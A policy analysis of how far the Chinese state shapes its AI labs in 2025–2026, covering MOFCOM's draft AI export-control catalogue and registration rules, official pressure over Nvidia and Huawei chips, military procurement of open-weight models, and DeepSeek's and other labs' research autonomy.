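| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| First release of new open weights | Automatic licence |
| A copy on the lab's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| A private copy of an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The automatic licence is for cases that officials consider fairly safe, and the spokesperson said it would "basically" allow companies to export as soon as they report. It would also cover running their own computing centres abroad, having chips manufactured there, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. An ordinary licence takes longer. Under the standing regulations on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to decide on an application, and the exporter may not begin serious negotiations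 with a buyer until they approve it.

The draft therefore restricts open models less than closed ones. Alibaba could publish Qwen3.8-Max under an automatic licence, after which anyone could run it anywhere. Baidu, which keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed, would need an ordinary licence to install the same kind of model for a single foreign customer. This is nearly the opposite of the roundtable's proposal to keep the most sensitive frontier models from the public.

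The draft also leaves a large gap, because a foreign company could use API access to distil a Chinese model, as Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing to Claude. If MOFCOM's main aim were to protect the labs' technical lead, it would probably have addressed this.

### Publishing a 2.5-trillion-parameter model

Suppose a lab in Beijing has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, a little smaller than Kimi K3, and wants to publish the weights. Under the draft, the lab would go through these steps.

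1. The lab checks its training data. If it used core data, it can't publish the weights at all, because the ban has no licensing procedure.
2. It checks the thresholds. The model has more than 2 trillion parameters, so its core technology is restricted even if it performs poorly.
3. If the new catalogue isn't yet in force, the lab registers the release with MOFCOM before uploading anything. If the catalogue is in force, it applies for an automatic licence.
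4. It uploads the weights. From then on the published technology is in the public domain, and a company in Brazil that downloads it needs no permission from China.

The exemption for public technology covers only what a lab has already published, so a new model isn't exempt until it is released. MOFCOM would therefore have to act before the release to stop the weights from getting out.

The lab would not have to do any of this to sell online access from servers in Beijing. If it put a copy of the model in its own data centre in Frankfurt to serve European customers faster, that would be an export even though it owns the data centre, and the lab would need the automatic licence. The CAC handles services to the Chinese public separately, through filing.

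The open release would not exempt training methods that the lab keeps secret. The lab would still need a licence to sell them to a foreign partner later, so the draft probably protects unpublished methods more than it protects the models.

### Registration since 16 October

The catalogue is only a draft, but the duty to register took effect on the day MOFCOM published it. It covers deals that a company had started but not finished. Under Announcement No. 48, an exporter of a listed technology must register before it

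- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- passes to a foreign owner or controller, if it owns the technology; or
- exports in any other way for which MOFCOM has told it to register.

The third case matches the sale of Manus closely. The fourth is open-ended, since MOFCOM could add cases by sending out a notice.

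On the form, the company has to describe itself and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. The announcement requires registration before export but doesn't mention approval, so formally the lab informs the ministry and goes ahead. An open release probably counts as licensing for use abroad, since an open licence gives foreigners permission to use the model. But it fits the form badly, because the lab gives the model away and can't know who will download it.

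Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and may ask either ministry if they have difficulty. Each question gives officials a chance to guide the company informally. A cautious lab will register when in doubt, partly because officials can bar people from leaving China over export violations.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were reportedly among the first to register. Late on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV, posted a commentary titled *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). It reported that both companies had registered smoothly since the announcement and had then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. It didn't name the models. If DeepSeek's release was its 17 October update to V4.1-Flash, its registration took a day at most.

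No other source seems to confirm this. The commentary was meant to calm talk that China was cutting off AI exports, and two famous labs registering without trouble was an ideal example. The account is still plausible, because officials had good reason to make the first registrations easy. For the same reason, two registrations in six days are a poor guide to how MOFCOM would handle a model it disliked.

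The public could comment until 15 November. MOFCOM doesn't seem to have published a final catalogue by early December, and it has set no date for one. Under the announcement, the labs have to register until the revised catalogue takes effect. They don't yet need licences for the newly listed technology.

### Beijing's reasons and the critics' reading

The ministry's position, which Xinhua also reported, is that this is a routine revision of a list China has changed several times since 2001, and that it isn't aimed at any country. The spokesperson said AI that writes malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and could endanger everyone if terrorists or criminals got hold of it. The government also wanted to encourage open source and international cooperation. Analysts who spoke to Global Times said China used to depend mostly on foreign technology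 and now exports its own, so it needs to keep core technology from leaving the country.

Foreign coverage put more weight on the rivalry with the United States. In AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters called the draft the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing views as vital to that competition. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said the draft showed how fragile the trade truce between the two countries was and warned that Washington might retaliate. In the same article, Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics noted that export controls are not usually bans, and Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, stressed that registration applies to investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

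Both sides seem partly right. The malware item fits the safety explanation well, especially since two of Reuters' sources said in July that officials were deeply worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to Chinese software. But the size threshold has little to do with safety, since a small model can be more dangerous than a huge one. It is also strange to call the revision "routine" when it required companies to register deals within hours. Concern about companies leaving China explains the ownership rule better. According to South Wind Window, the Manus case pushed the policy forward. The Straits Times reported that the authorities were also investigating other start-ups that had moved abroad for possible breaches of export control law.

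But the critics' reading doesn't explain why a government intent on denying technology to America would give open releases an automatic licence, since American companies can download the weights too. Chinese leaders probably think they gain more from foreigners using Chinese models than they lose by letting them study the weights. Three months earlier in Shanghai, Xi had praised open-source development.

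The labs may also have talked officials out of stricter rules. Work on the draft began in the first half of 2026. Two lawyers from the firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries kept changing to follow developments in the industry, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. Companies still wanted clearer instructions on how to comply. Lawyers talking to a state outlet would be unlikely to complain, but the change since July also suggests that the labs had influence. It isn't clear evidence of that, because open release had supporters at the top of the Party as well as in the labs.

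### Does a release licence decide what gets built?

Under the draft, labs mostly don't need MOFCOM's permission to make money, so they have less reason to design their models to get it. A lab that failed to get a licence for its open weights could still train the model, sell it in China and offer it online to the rest of the world. Moonshot would lose developers who run Kimi on their own machines, along with some of its reputation, but it would still have a business. MOFCOM would have more influence over a company that makes its money by installing private models for foreign banks and governments.

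A model in the world's top ten is restricted at any size, so a frontier lab would gain little by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid the thresholds. The thresholds might affect a weaker lab, which could stay outside the controls by keeping its model smaller.

The rule on core data could do more to change what labs build. If a ministry offers a lab valuable restricted records and the lab trains its main model on them, that model's weights can never legally leave China. A lab that wants to release its main model's weights abroad would have to refuse the records or train a separate model on them, which would take chips and engineers from the main one. This would be steering, because the lab can refuse the data and forgo whatever the ministry was offering.

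The draft rule would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code, but it wouldn't stop a lab from developing it for use in China. Reuters reported that worry about Mythos had led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. If the rule affects that work at all, it would make Chinese buyers relatively more attractive.

Much of this could change without a new catalogue. The promise that automatic licences will "basically" be immediate leaves room for delay, and a lab that has announced a launch date is in a weak position to argue. Officials could hold up the licence until the lab dropped a feature or agreed to help with a state project. Such bargaining is plausible, since Anthropic made commitments to Washington while a US order kept its models off the market in June. But nobody has reported MOFCOM delaying or refusing a release so far.

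### The decision areas affected

The rules affect release most directly. They amount to supervision, because the lab decides what to publish and when, and the ministry could stop it only in defined cases. On paper, that supervision is quite light for open-weight models.

MOFCOM will learn which foreign companies license a lab's technology and for what purpose. Under the final catalogue, it could refuse to allow a private installation for one of them, but it could not block the far larger number of customers who use a model online.

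The draft has smaller effects on capital, staff and data. Registration adds another check on capital when a foreigner takes control of a lab. A longer catalogue adds to the techniques that a lab's staff can't freely discuss abroad. The ban on exporting models trained on core data gives labs that want to export their models a reason not to train on that data. The chip items cover exports of chip technology and don't limit which chips a lab may use for training. The draft doesn't set a lab's research aims.

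## Has the state told labs which chips to use or given them military work?

MOFCOM's draft doesn't limit which chips a lab may train on, but other officials have tried to influence that choice since early 2025. They encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and they later let big technology companies bring far fewer of Nvidia's H200 chips into mainland China than the companies wanted. The evidence that the state has given labs military work is much weaker, because an army can download an open-weight model without asking its maker.

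### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

The main account is a Financial Times article of 14 August 2025, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). It cites three people familiar with the matter, who said the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's after the company released its R1 model that January. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train R2, the planned successor, on Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users.

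Training demands more of the chips than inference does. Thousands of them have to exchange results constantly for weeks, so one faulty chip or slow link can hold up all the others, while a fault during inference affects only some users. The Ascend chips were weak in the ways that matter most for training. They were unstable, had slower links and came with worse software, according to forum notes on the story in SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the team still couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

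It is unclear which officials encouraged DeepSeek, or what they offered or threatened. Some retellings make the instruction sound firmer, such as The Register's, carried in Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, in which DeepSeek "faced pressure" to train on Huawei's chips. "Encouraged" is more reliable because it comes from the newspaper that spoke to the sources. It also fits later events, since DeepSeek returned to Nvidia, nobody has reported a punishment, and a year later officials included DeepSeek among the companies that could buy H200s.

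DeepSeek also had reason to try Ascend regardless of what officials said, because it might lose Nvidia, its main supplier. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American rules. According to TechNode (2025), 30,000 of the 50,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek reportedly used for R1 were H20s.

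Trying to use Huawei's chips may have delayed DeepSeek by a few months, but nobody outside the company can separate that from other causes of delay. The Financial Times' sources called the Huawei problems the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. In June, The Information had instead attributed the delay to a shortage of H20s and Liang Wenfeng's dissatisfaction with the model's performance, according to TechNode. Both accounts could be right, since a lab short of Nvidia chips has more reason to persist with Huawei's, and failed training runs could also explain Liang's dissatisfaction. DeepSeek's next new model, released in August, was V3.1 rather than R2.

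On this evidence, the state was steering DeepSeek, and fairly gently. The lab could probably have refused, though it would have lost some goodwill. Whether it could have refused before trying is harder to know, because telling an official that it had tried and failed would be much safer than saying no.

### Pressure on Nvidia purchases

The US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, and Chinese officials soon began discouraging companies from buying the chip. The CAC publicly summoned Nvidia on 31 July over its alleged security risks. Beijing moved to restrict purchases after Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that America didn't sell China even its third-best chips, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that officials warned AI companies off the H20 over security and quality concerns.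 Officials also demanded that companies justify their orders, which OODA Loop's summary of the Financial Times describes as a way to promote chips from Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon.

The pressure then spread to other chips.

| Date | What officials reportedly did | Form | What companies could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Questioned Nvidia about the H20 and told buyers to justify orders | Public summons of Nvidia; private guidance to buyers | Buy with a justification |
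| September 2025 | Told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Private instruction from the CAC | Use the Nvidia chips they already had |
| November 2025 | Required new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips | Unpublished guidance | Put foreign chips in privately funded centres |
| July 2026 | Told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s | Private notice | Apply, giving a number and reasons |
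| August 2026 | Let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent | Case-by-case import licences | Keep most of their allowance outside the mainland |
| November 2026 | Withheld approval for large-scale H200 imports | No published order | Use the roughly 10,000 chips that several large companies had each obtained |

No published rule seems to forbid labs from buying Nvidia chips. Almost everything in the table rests on anonymous sources, though several newsrooms have reported parts of it, and Nvidia's sales figures confirm that some H200s got through. Officials can relax informal guidance without repealing anything, but labs can't plan next year's training around rules they haven't seen.

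Nvidia also designed the RTX Pro 6000D for China. According to the Financial Times, several companies had planned to order tens of thousands and had begun testing them when the CAC told them to stop. Officials overrode a choice the companies had already made, but this was still supervision by the definitions used here, because they ruled out one chip, and not a very powerful one, without telling anybody what to buy instead.

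The data-centre guidance was stricter. Reuters reported that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The guidance doesn't bind labs that build their own data centres with private money, but it does affect labs that accept cheap computing power from a city, because that computing power will increasingly come from Chinese chips. This is a form of steering, since labs can turn the city's offer down.

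### The H200 ration

The H200 is a much better chip for training than the H20, and the US government allowed its sale to approved Chinese customers from the end of 2025. It approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In late January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had given conditional approval for some purchases. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

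Chinese officials began to relent that same month. They told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that the companies could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it wanted and why. The total under discussion was about 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Analysts thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency (quoted in Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*).

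The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each.

Such a ration wouldn't stop a company from training a strong model. At 40% of their peak speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H200s would take about six weeks to do the 1.4 × 10^25 operations needed to train the hypothetical 2.5-trillion-parameter model described earlier. A training run at MOFCOM's proposed threshold of 10^26 operations would take more than nine months. Companies also have older chips and can rent computing power abroad. The ration mostly limits how large a model they can train in China and how many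 experiments they can run before committing to one.

About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At around $27,000 each, a price Reuters reported at the end of 2025, that revenue would cover about 89,000 chips. Either nobody had yet paid for most of the stockpile or the two sources gave too high a figure.

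On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. The halt itself should not be counted as an act of the Chinese state. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in is one obvious explanation, but Nvidia's previous chief executive had just resigned and the US government had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

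Before the halt, though, the companies and the state were in conflict over chips, and the state won. The companies asked for more than 400,000 chips, officials considered allowing half as many, and reported deliveries were far smaller still. No company is known to have defied the limit, and it's hard to see how one could, because customs officers can stop a shipment at the border.

This is the reported chip measure that comes closest to direction. A limit on imports is supervision if a lab can use the chips it gets however it likes. But officials asked each company for its reasons, and if they approve chips for some kinds of work and not others, they are helping to choose the work. It isn't publicly known how they weigh the reasons, and a lab's answer may have had no effect.

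A university with deep ties to the Chinese army bought Nvidia H200s in October despite the restrictions, according to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). If researchers with such close ties to the army prefer Nvidia, it's not surprising that private labs do too.

### What the labs used in 2026

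DeepSeek has talked more about the chips that can run its models than about the chips that train them. Fortune reported that when DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, it said the model's new number format suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips". The format affects how the model stores its parameters, which makes it easier to run on those chips but doesn't show which chips DeepSeek trained it on. Before releasing V4 in 2026, DeepSeek reportedly let Chinese chipmakers test the model early, but not the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Early testing would also help the model run well on Chinese hardware from the first day.

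DeepSeek very probably still did most of its training on Nvidia chips. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. The official was anonymous and had an interest in making the claim, but Liang's leaked remarks to investors that summer about China's reliance on Nvidia support it.

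Zhipu went further with Chinese hardware. In January 2026 it announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, and in February it said that its language model GLM-5 could run on chips from Huawei and several other Chinese makers. These announcements pleased Chinese officials, but Zhipu has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since January 2025 and can't legally buy Nvidia's advanced chips. American policy therefore explains its use of Chinese chips at least as well as Chinese policy does. There doesn't seem to be a similarly clear public account of which chips Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun used to train their 2026 models.

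Labs have moved to Chinese chips fastest where the chips were good enough or the labs had no alternative. DeepSeek tried training its models on the chips officials wanted it to use, then used other chips that worked.

### The US claims about DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and defence companies, and had provided technology services to military research institutes. The official also alleged that DeepSeek shared user data with Beijing's surveillance network. Reuters couldn't independently verify the procurement data.

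These claims would show very different things. A mention in a procurement record may only mean that a military buyer wanted software that works with DeepSeek's models. If DeepSeek had sent engineers to a military institute, the company itself would be doing military work, though it might have chosen to do so for the money. The official said that the support went beyond the army's use of free models, but didn't publish a contract or name an institute.

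DeepSeek doesn't seem to have answered the allegations in public. Beijing responded to earlier suspicions in general terms in February 2025, when several governments were banning DeepSeek's app from official devices. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. That denial doesn't cover much of the cooperation that worries foreigners, because the National Intelligence Law makes it legal.

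### What the army wanted to buy

The most detailed public evidence comes from the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, released on 20 November. They mainly investigated how American companies build Chinese open-weight models into their products, but they also examined Chinese military purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes.

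| Date of notice | What the military buyer wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models to develop software and AI agents on a network cut off from the internet | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
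| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where staff practise attacking computer systems | DeepSeek |

These notices are good evidence that the Chinese army wants to use the labs' models, including for cyberattack training. They don't show that any lab sold the army anything. The May notice was only a request for comments, and the committees didn't identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. In several cases the buyer named more than one lab's models, which suggests it had no special arrangement with any of them. A contractor could have downloaded the weights and installed them on the army's servers without contacting the lab.

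American companies use the same models this way. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb's example suggests that the People's Liberation Army can also run Qwen without Alibaba's help.

In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had also used an American model. They built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, although Meta's licence forbade military use. Military use of an open-weight model therefore doesn't show that its developer is working for the Chinese state.

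DeepSeek's licence for its original V3 model, released in December 2024, similarly prohibited military use "in any way". A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive standard licence with no such condition. Officials may have wanted the change, but a simpler explanation is that DeepSeek wanted its model to be used as widely as possible. The old ban would have been nearly impossible to enforce on an isolated military network anyway.

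Once a lab had published its model's weights, it couldn't refuse the army or anyone else as a user. It gave up that power by publishing them, which it had commercial reasons to do.

### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The House report's annex on Zhipu makes the more serious claim that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the army's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the bureau had a line of contact into Zhipu. American intelligence agencies generally use that phrase for information that is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated for a firmer judgement.

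Unlike a download, an office visit requires someone at the company to let the visitors in. But the committees did not say what was discussed. The visitors could have been buying a product, asking for help with a cyber weapon, or warning Zhipu that foreign spies were after its models. Zhipu would be an obvious company for a cyber unit to visit because, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, a US government agency identified its newest model as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks released so far.

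The chairmen may know more than they published, since they received classified briefings (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) and their report has a classified annex. They were also arguing for tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they had reason to include anything that looked bad. Neither Zhipu nor Beijing seems to have responded publicly to the claim about the visits. When the US government put Zhipu on the Entity List for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, the company said the decision had no factual basis.

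Bloomberg identified four Z.ai co-founders as participants in a research project partly funded by CGTRI, a Chinese institute, according to EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026). MI5, Britain's domestic security service, says the institute has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, but its September alert about the institute didn't mention Z.ai or the project. This research tie is fairly indirect and doesn't show that the ministry has any say over Z.ai's models. Academics often take part in projects with several funders, and the four could presumably have stayed out of this one.

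Z.ai's known state backers also look more like development agencies than the army. In 2025 it raised money from investors tied to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, cities that compete for AI companies much as they do for car factories. This makes it less likely that the company began as a front for the security services. But it is weak evidence about the visits, because an army unit can visit a company without owning shares in it.

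If the bureau did ask Zhipu for help, the company would have had little chance of refusing, because the intelligence law covers the army's intelligence agencies as well as civilian ones. Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands and stayed in business, but no Chinese lab is publicly known to have tried refusing the Chinese army. An order to build a tool for the Cyberspace Force would count as direction over both the company's customers and its research aims. The visits make such an order somewhat more likely, but a sales meeting or a security briefing would explain them about as well.

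### Which decisions these cases reach

Officials have overruled the labs most clearly on chips. They did so mostly through supervision, barring some chips and limiting others, though they also steered DeepSeek towards Huawei with encouragement that it could eventually set aside. Requesting reasons in the H200 applications would let officials influence research aims as well, and the chip shortage limits research in any case.

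Most of the military evidence is about who uses or buys the labs' models. The army very probably uses several labs' models, but it may not be a customer of any of them. There is no public evidence so far that a lab changed its research to suit the army or lent it staff, apart from the US official's unsupported claim about DeepSeek's technology services.

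## Do the labs still set their own research course?

There is no documented case since January 2025 of Chinese officials ordering a private lab to start, stop or delay a general-purpose model. The closest case is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips, which officials encouraged and may have delayed the lab by some months. Officials wanted DeepSeek to use different hardware, but they are not known to have asked for a different model. The labs have less freedom over their pace than over their aims, and in late 2026 the most visible new limits on their pace came from the United States.

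### Liang Wenfeng's stated aims

Most of the evidence on research aims concerns DeepSeek. Chinese AI founders tend to avoid the media, as OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* points out, but Liang has explained his thinking at length at least three times.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* in May 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches human abilities) was probably one of the hardest things his team could try next. In July 2024 he told the same outlet that AGI was still the goal and that selling cloud services was a sideline, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*. The third account is a record, leaked in July 2026, of a four-hour online meeting with investors on 20 May.

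Liang hasn't confirmed the leaked record, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li wrote about it, but it is probably genuine in substance. Two months before the leak, Bloomberg reported that Liang was telling investors he would put AGI and open models ahead of quick revenue, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. His reported annoyance at the leak would also be strange if the words were invented.

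According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, DeepSeek wants a model that can keep learning after its training ends. Liang said that nobody had found a method that really worked, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but no success yet. He wanted the next model to be useful to DeepSeek's own staff first, so that they could build the one after it faster. Among products, he ranked coding agents first and agents for finance or medicine well behind.

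The state's AI Plus campaign is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, but Liang plans to leave much of that to others. A national fund still bought shares in DeepSeek the next month. This is one of the few visible cases where a lab's goals and the state's differ, and they differ only mildly. Nobody has reported that officials asked DeepSeek for a medical agent, and a hospital supplier can build one on DeepSeek's open weights without Liang's help.

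According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour session. Party leaders mention safe and controllable AI so often that a founder reciting the official line would surely have mentioned it too.

But Liang does consider what the state wants. ChinaTalk finds that he has "somewhat settled into the national-champion role". Huawei apparently allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang said that bigger rivals needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that his main reason for buying Huawei's chips was to support a Chinese hardware industry. He may believe in that cause, or he may be buying what he thinks officials would like him to buy, and the purchase doesn't show which.

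Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek had to be able to survive as a business because "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, and the national fund invested soon afterwards. But a fund that buys shares expects a return, so DeepSeek still has to earn money.

Liang's stated aim hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, even as DeepSeek became famous, he attended meetings with Xi and the premier, and officials began restricting his researchers' travel. This is limited evidence, because founders talk about grand missions to attract recruits and money. But telling investors that revenue can wait is unlikely to please them, which makes his stated aim more believable than most mission statements.

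DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had no plans to raise money in 2024, but two years later he raised billions of dollars. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into fundraising. If so, DeepSeek made the biggest change in how it funds its research in response to an American competitor.

### How a project starts

In the 2024 interview, Liang called DeepSeek "entirely bottom-up". Researchers found their own roles, and anyone with an idea could use the training chips without approval. Managers put more resources behind an idea once it showed promise.

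His best example was multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the large amount of chip memory a language model needs to keep a working record of the text as it writes. A young researcher at DeepSeek thought of it after studying how designs for this part of a model were evolving. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea, and after months of work the new design needed only 5–13% of the usual memory. This helped DeepSeek cut its prices, which set off the price war of 2024.

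By 2026 the lab was larger but reportedly still gave its researchers a lot of freedom. According to ChinaTalk, management tried to limit mandatory tasks to half of employees' working time and supported whatever they chose to do with the rest, as long as computing power was available. Liang told investors that exploratory research, which he compared to a lucky dip, used very few chips.

Officials would find this kind of work hard to direct. To stop the new attention design at the start, someone in a ministry would have had to know what one young researcher was sketching and understand why it mattered. Control gets easier once an idea needs thousands of chips and a large team. If the state ever starts choosing projects, it will probably do so at that stage, by deciding which of a lab's existing ideas get chips.

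Much of the work is routine rather than exploratory. Liang said that about half the company, including half of its core researchers, was labelling data, which means preparing the examples from which a model learns. He attributed this to the cost of buying good examples. Few of those researchers would probably have chosen this work, but there is no sign that the state was involved in the decision.

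DeepSeek also chose its own staff. Liang said in 2024 that he hired for passion and curiosity, and that the team behind the V2 model was mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, none of whom had come back from abroad.

### What the papers and products add

The labs' technical papers mostly support the founders' accounts. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on its V3 model describes training on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip with slower links that Nvidia made for China, and explains at length how the lab worked around those links. DeepSeek was solving problems caused by a shortage of good chips. MiniMax built its M1 model of June 2025 around a form of attention that needs less computation, then returned to the ordinary form for M2 that October. Its engineers explained publicly that the M1 form had done worse on complicated reasoning.

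Papers are good evidence of how a lab built a model but much weaker evidence of why it chose to. A lab would not disclose in a paper that a ministry had told it to drop a project, and abandoned projects seldom become papers.

Customers affect research too, and they differ from lab to lab. DeepSeek gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay for online access to its models. Liang considered closing its consumer products in 2025 but kept them because the users were so loyal. The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million or more in July 2026, enough that it can ignore a few customers. According to their listing documents, Zhipu (now Z.ai) used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on clients' own systems, while MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, largely from consumer apps. ByteDance's Doubao has an enormous audience, and the company has mostly kept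 its best models closed.

Judging by where their money comes from, Z.ai seems the most exposed to steering through government contracts, and MiniMax less so. No good public account describes how Z.ai, MiniMax or StepFun choose their projects. DeepSeek, which had no outside investors until June 2026, is probably the least typical of the start-up labs.

### What slows the labs in late 2026

Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, a flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) summarises a Reuters report in which a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American labs' defences against distillation, which were becoming "more and more effective". Z.ai now hopes to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on computing power could push the release into early 2027 or later. To fill the gap, it released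 GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size.

Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it loses all its computing power abroad, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, so Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. Cornelißen (2026) stresses in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that all these details come from insiders. Neither company answered Reuters. A lab might also blame Washington for delays that have other causes.

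The new limits come from a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese labs had been using American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. Cornelißen cites The Information's report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. Supplying a data centre outside the US now requires an export licence if the centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Existing operators have 90 days to apply.

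That threshold is low for a frontier lab. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about a year and a half to train the hypothetical 2.5-trillion-parameter model that 10,000 H200s could train in six weeks. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information, and has rented more computing power in Europe.

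The rule can't be the main reason that Z.ai missed November, since it took effect only in the second half of that month. The defences against distillation explain that delay better. They also seem to be affecting Moonshot. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has begun learning from Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out. Moonshot denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited its own changes to the model's architecture, but both could have contributed.

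Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) concludes from Liang's remarks that computing power is the only thing keeping the best Chinese labs from catching up. But Liang told the investors that the bottleneck for high-quality training examples was time, because American labs had started earlier, and that neither money nor chips would speed things up much. He expected Chinese labs to handle that problem fairly well within a year. Chips are very probably the largest limit on the labs, but they don't seem to be the only one.

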